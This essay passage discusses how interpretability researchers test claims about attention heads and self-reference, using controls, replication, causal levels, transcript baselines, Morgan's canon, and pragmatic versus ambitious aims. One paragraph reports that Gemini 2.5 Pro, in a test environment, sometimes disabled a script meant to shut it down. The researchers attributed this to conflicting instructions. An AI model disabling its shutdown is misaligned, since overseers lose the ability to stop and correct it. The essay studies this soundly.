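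If third-person accuracy falls only to 90 percent, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the result supports specificity. Two further controls could still overturn that conclusion. The researchers should ablate the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, preferably heads that matter as much for unrelated text. If this also produced a gap of about 29 points, first-person questions would be easier to disrupt in general. The researchers should also test plain copying, using prompts that mention nobody and require the model to repeat a word. If copying accuracy fell from 95 to 64 percent, the heads would probably be copying heads, and the first-person questions might depend on them more because the answers to those questions appear in the prompt.

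A result could pass both controls and still be misleading. The ablated heads might contribute equally to first- and third-person questions, while backup heads compensate for their loss only on third-person ones. Accuracy on the two kinds of question would then differ by 29 points even though the original heads weren't specialized for either. To test for this, the researchers would have to look for heads whose effect grows after the ablation and disable those too.

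The matched control matters even when several other kinds of evidence agree. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't assign a role to attention heads without matched interventions, even if a behaviour depends on the heads, their activations reveal the relevant information, and researchers can reverse their ablation. In the invented example, heads that process every kind of speaker could have all three properties.

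### New wordings, seeds and models

A mechanism that researchers find in one model, with one set of sentence templates, may be specific to that model or those templates. The easiest check is to change the wording. Biderman and colleagues recommend inputs on which the proposed mechanism would still work but the rival shortcuts would fail. For example, a pronoun test can put the customer's sentence first.

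Random seeds are a less obvious source of variation. A seed sets a network's initial weights and often the order of its training data, so two networks with the same design and data can end up with different internals. Biderman and colleagues cite work that followed circuits through training and across model sizes, and found that the general mechanisms were consistent but the individual components involved changed considerably. In another study they cite, the attention heads most responsible for choosing between senses of a word were in different layers from seed to seed.

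If we required the same heads to appear in every model, we would reject findings that are correct at the level of the algorithm. For example, many models could have name mover heads in positions other than head 9 of layer 9. But if researchers decide what counts as the same mechanism after looking at the second model, they can find a resemblance almost anywhere. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, a page from an online project on standards of evidence, recommends stating the matching rule first.

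Replication doesn't rule out a flaw that every study shares. If ten models all seem to have a self-reference direction, but the prompts about the self are always longer than the others, the direction might respond to prompt length in all ten. A genuine mechanism might also exist in only one model, in which case it would support a claim about that model but not about language models in general.

Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should also study how a mechanism develops during training. In one example, language models suddenly developed an internal representation of syntax shortly before they improved at grammar. Researchers changed when this representation appeared and confirmed that it caused the improvement. A similar experiment on self-reference could delay the formation of the suspected heads. If first-person accuracy then improved later than usual while third-person accuracy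 improved on schedule, that would be good evidence of specificity, and it wouldn't require ablating a trained network.

The timing of development is weaker evidence without an intervention. Many abilities improve at the same stage of training, and some structures are left over from an earlier stage. Researchers once hoped to understand image networks through neurons that respond to a single class of object. Biderman and colleagues report that these neurons harm performance and are left over from early training.

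### Claims no broader than the measurement

Researchers often give a circuit a name that goes beyond what their experiment showed. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* describes how this typically happens. A patching experiment yields a list of heads, the researchers name the heads after what they appear to do, and a few sentences later they write that the model "computes indirect object identification". The list identifies components, the names describe an algorithm, and the last phrase describes the problem the model solves, so each needs its own evidence. The page also notes that indirect object identification might be a special case of "contextual coreference resolution", and that this remains untested.

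Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims with a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three levels. Applied to the technician passage, they are:

- An association: the technician's pronoun is recoverable from the activations at the gap.
- An intervention: changing those activations changes how often the model answers "they" on the tested passages.
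- A counterfactual: on this particular passage, the model would have answered "he" if that information had been different.

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. A successful intervention doesn't rule out that other parts of the model could produce the same effect, so Joshi and colleagues describe the result as an effect of the chosen ablation and not yet a unique location. For the same reason, "a circuit for pronouns" is safer than "the circuit for pronouns". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) adds that controlling a model's output is different from explaining how the unmodified model computes it.

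The length of an answer also limits what researchers can claim. Barez and colleagues point out that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one particular token. These methods can be applied to "they" in the technician passage, but a model's description of its own beliefs may run to several paragraphs, and a circuit for the first word would not explain the rest.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers should state what they must assume to infer a cause from their results. It audited ten papers for such statements, including the one on the names circuit in GPT-2 small. For example, researchers might assume that replacing activations with averages leaves the rest of the network in a normal state. Other researchers can test that assumption once it is stated.

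Careful wording can also prevent false disagreements. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly correct, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms after a paper appears, and turn what they learn into shared guidelines. Examples of these guidelines include testing on random samples instead of selected ones, running the method on random models or scrambled labels, and following up a correlation with an intervention. They warn against treating the guidelines as a checklist, because a study that meets all of them can seem more rigorous than it is.

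Researchers can word a claim carefully by claiming almost nothing. "In GPT-2 small, on these 15 templates, ablating these heads lowers this score" goes no further than the measurement, but we learn little from it except that the heads matter. A narrow claim becomes interesting when it also rules out a plausible rival explanation.

### Whether the finding beats reading the transcript

Looking inside a model takes effort, so it is reasonable to check whether one could reach the same conclusion without it. Anthropic's August 2026 study *Would this change your answer?* mainly examined this question. Its method, CHIVE, uses AI agents to find unexpected behaviour in a model's ordinary responses, then edits the prompts to find the cause. The study also tested for privileged access and found none.

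In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. The misleading names caused nearly all of these errors, which fell to 1 of 30 when the investigating agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of a tool that reads the model's activations. The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the probability that the predictor rated a random true claim above a random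 false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available to the predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| With a sparse autoencoder, which lists active features | 0.812 |
| With an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations | 0.810 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words | 0.808 |

None of the tools helped. The result was the same with a second target model and with GPT-5.5 as the predictor. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, the natural-language autoencoder lowered the score from 0.793 to 0.654.

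The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. Among 479 claims where the edit mattered, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the link for only three. Its output was sometimes misleading. Gemma once named a streaming channel "xqc" because the prompt contained that name as a default setting for an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

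In a summary of the study, the researchers write that causal claims based on the output of such tools should count only as "suggestive evidence". This applies to the argument that a model has a self-concept because a "self" feature is active when it says "I". The feature may be active because the transcript is about the model, which any reader can see.

The study provides much less evidence about circuits. The researchers excluded ablation and activation patching because a predictor with these tools could come close to running the experiment whose result it was meant to predict. Most of the behaviours were also fairly simple, and changing the prompt could reveal their causes.

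A finding about a model's internals can be true even if it predicts the model's answers no better than the transcript does. The rule "copy the name that was not repeated" predicts most of GPT-2's answers on the names task, and knowing which 26 heads do the copying would hardly improve those predictions, but the heads still exist. Comparing the predictions shows when internal evidence is worth the effort of collecting it. We can test whether a model is following the latest pronoun by changing the customer's pronoun and seeing if the answer changes, but we have to look inside the model to learn whether it binds "they" to the technician in advance or searches for the technician at the gap.

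### Morgan's canon and the burden of proof

Evidence will often be too weak to decide between a special mechanism and ordinary processing. Psychologists who study animals have long faced a similar problem. In 1894 C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that they should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if one lower on the psychological scale could account for it. Applied to language models, this rule, now known as Morgan's canon, favours explanations based on copying and binding over those based on a theory of mind or a sense of self.

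*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* draws a parallel with research on whether animals understand minds. On one view in that field, researchers must first reject the simpler hypothesis that the animal only predicts behaviour. By the same standard, if a model passes the Sally-Anne test, researchers would first have to reject the hypothesis that it retrieves the place the story links to Sally.

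However, "simpler" has several meanings. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* argues that people have misread Morgan's rule as a preference for simple explanations, when his scale ranked psychological processes from lower to higher. These two standards can conflict. For example, a single head that responds to the word "I" would involve fewer steps than binding with three kinds of retrieval signal, but it would be dedicated to self-reference, whereas the model uses binding for many purposes. The shared mechanism is therefore simpler only if we count mechanisms rather than the steps in each one.

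The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that a claim about simplicity depends on a background theory that makes the simpler model more plausible. In some cases, the generic explanation has this support. Researchers have found induction heads that work on random tokens and binding tags that transfer between tasks, so we already have reason to expect these mechanisms when a model processes a story about beliefs. A vague appeal to "pattern matching" lacks such support because it leaves unspecified which patterns the model matches and which answers would count against the explanation.

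The deflationary explanation needs evidence too. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine arguments that try to debunk all talk of mental states in language models. A critic who makes such an argument has to show that the alternative explains the behaviour better. Yamakoshi and colleagues tested one alternative, simple word associations, and it failed on most of the pairs that their model got right.

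In *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, Curry reads Morgan's canon as a call for the least mentalistic interpretation that is fair to the evidence. On this reading, researchers can adopt mentalistic explanations, but not by default.

Critics also object that the comparison with people is often unfair. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns of "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of human ability. A skeptic may conclude that a model has no theory of mind because it tracks beliefs by binding objects to characters, but people may also pass false-belief tests partly by general-purpose processes. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* argues that if the processes in people and models proved similar, researchers would have to decide whether to call them belief attribution in both cases or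 in neither.

Researchers can start from different defaults. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* argues that comparative psychology benefits from competition between people who lean towards human-like explanations and people who lean away from them. That is sensible advice for choosing what to investigate, but in a published conclusion the burden of proof should fall on whoever makes the more specific claim. If third-person accuracy drops as far as first-person accuracy in the invented example, the researchers have not shown a self-reference mechanism. To claim that there is none, they would need a narrower interval around zero and probably several kinds of intervention.

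### What a generic mechanism can teach

Evidence that a model uses a generic mechanism is a positive result because it helps researchers predict how the model will fail. For example, models are worse at retrieving entities by position from the middle of a long list. If belief tracking relies on ordinary binding, models should also confuse the beliefs of characters in the middle of a long cast, even when the story is otherwise easy. A score on the Sally-Anne test could not predict this error.

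Generic mechanisms have also been useful to engineers. Induction heads are very generic, and their discovery is among the most influential findings about language models. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, it led to better state space models (an alternative to the transformer), such as H3 and BASED.

### The true algorithm or a useful explanation

Researchers also disagree about what an explanation is for. Some want to discover the algorithm the model really uses, while others judge an explanation by what they can do with it.

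In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how an interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved from the first aim towards the second. The team's longer statement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for a real goal, and trying the simplest methods first. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and made them reconstruct activations more accurately, but could not tell how useful a given improvement was. It learned more from practical tests, including one where the autoencoders mostly failed to make classifiers more reliable on unfamiliar data.

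One of the team's investigations involved a similar choice between a special and an ordinary explanation. In a test environment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. After reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers suspected that it was confused, rather than driven by self-preservation, because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They ended the investigation there, without looking at any activations.

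The prompt change is good evidence that conflicting instructions caused the behaviour in that environment. It doesn't show how the model weighs instructions, or whether it would comply in a different setting. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts such incomplete understanding if it solves the problem at hand. It also allows the practical task to be a test of understanding, such as making a prediction that could turn out false.

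*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply by an OpenAI researcher, defends the search for complete explanations. It compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger. A method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. The post also reports that in models trained to have very few connections, researchers could explain behaviours about as complex as the names task with only half a dozen attention channels and neurons, whereas the GPT-2 circuit has 26 whole heads. These new models were built to be easier to understand, so the comparison doesn't show that existing models are equally simple. The post concedes that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests available.

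A commenter on that post doubts that anyone could completely understand a large model, because it has absorbed so much detail about the world. Even approximate explanations are hard to trust, because models contain backup heads and heads that make the right answer less likely. By contrast, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if internal methods must always be compared with methods that take less effort, researchers will keep the work that wins the comparison, which may not be the work that produces understanding.

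For claims about reference, the two aims are closer than this debate suggests. Suppose a company wants to stop a model from making false statements about itself and plans to disable the heads responsible. The model should still answer questions about other people and systems if those heads are specific to self-reference, but it will get worse at them if the heads are generic, as in the invented example, where third-person accuracy falls to 62 percent. The company therefore needs to know which kind of heads they are, even if it cares only about results.

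Joshi and colleagues make the related point that when a method works on one set of prompts, any prediction about new prompts relies on assumptions about what stays the same. If the company tests its change only on questions about the model, it won't learn what else the change has broken.
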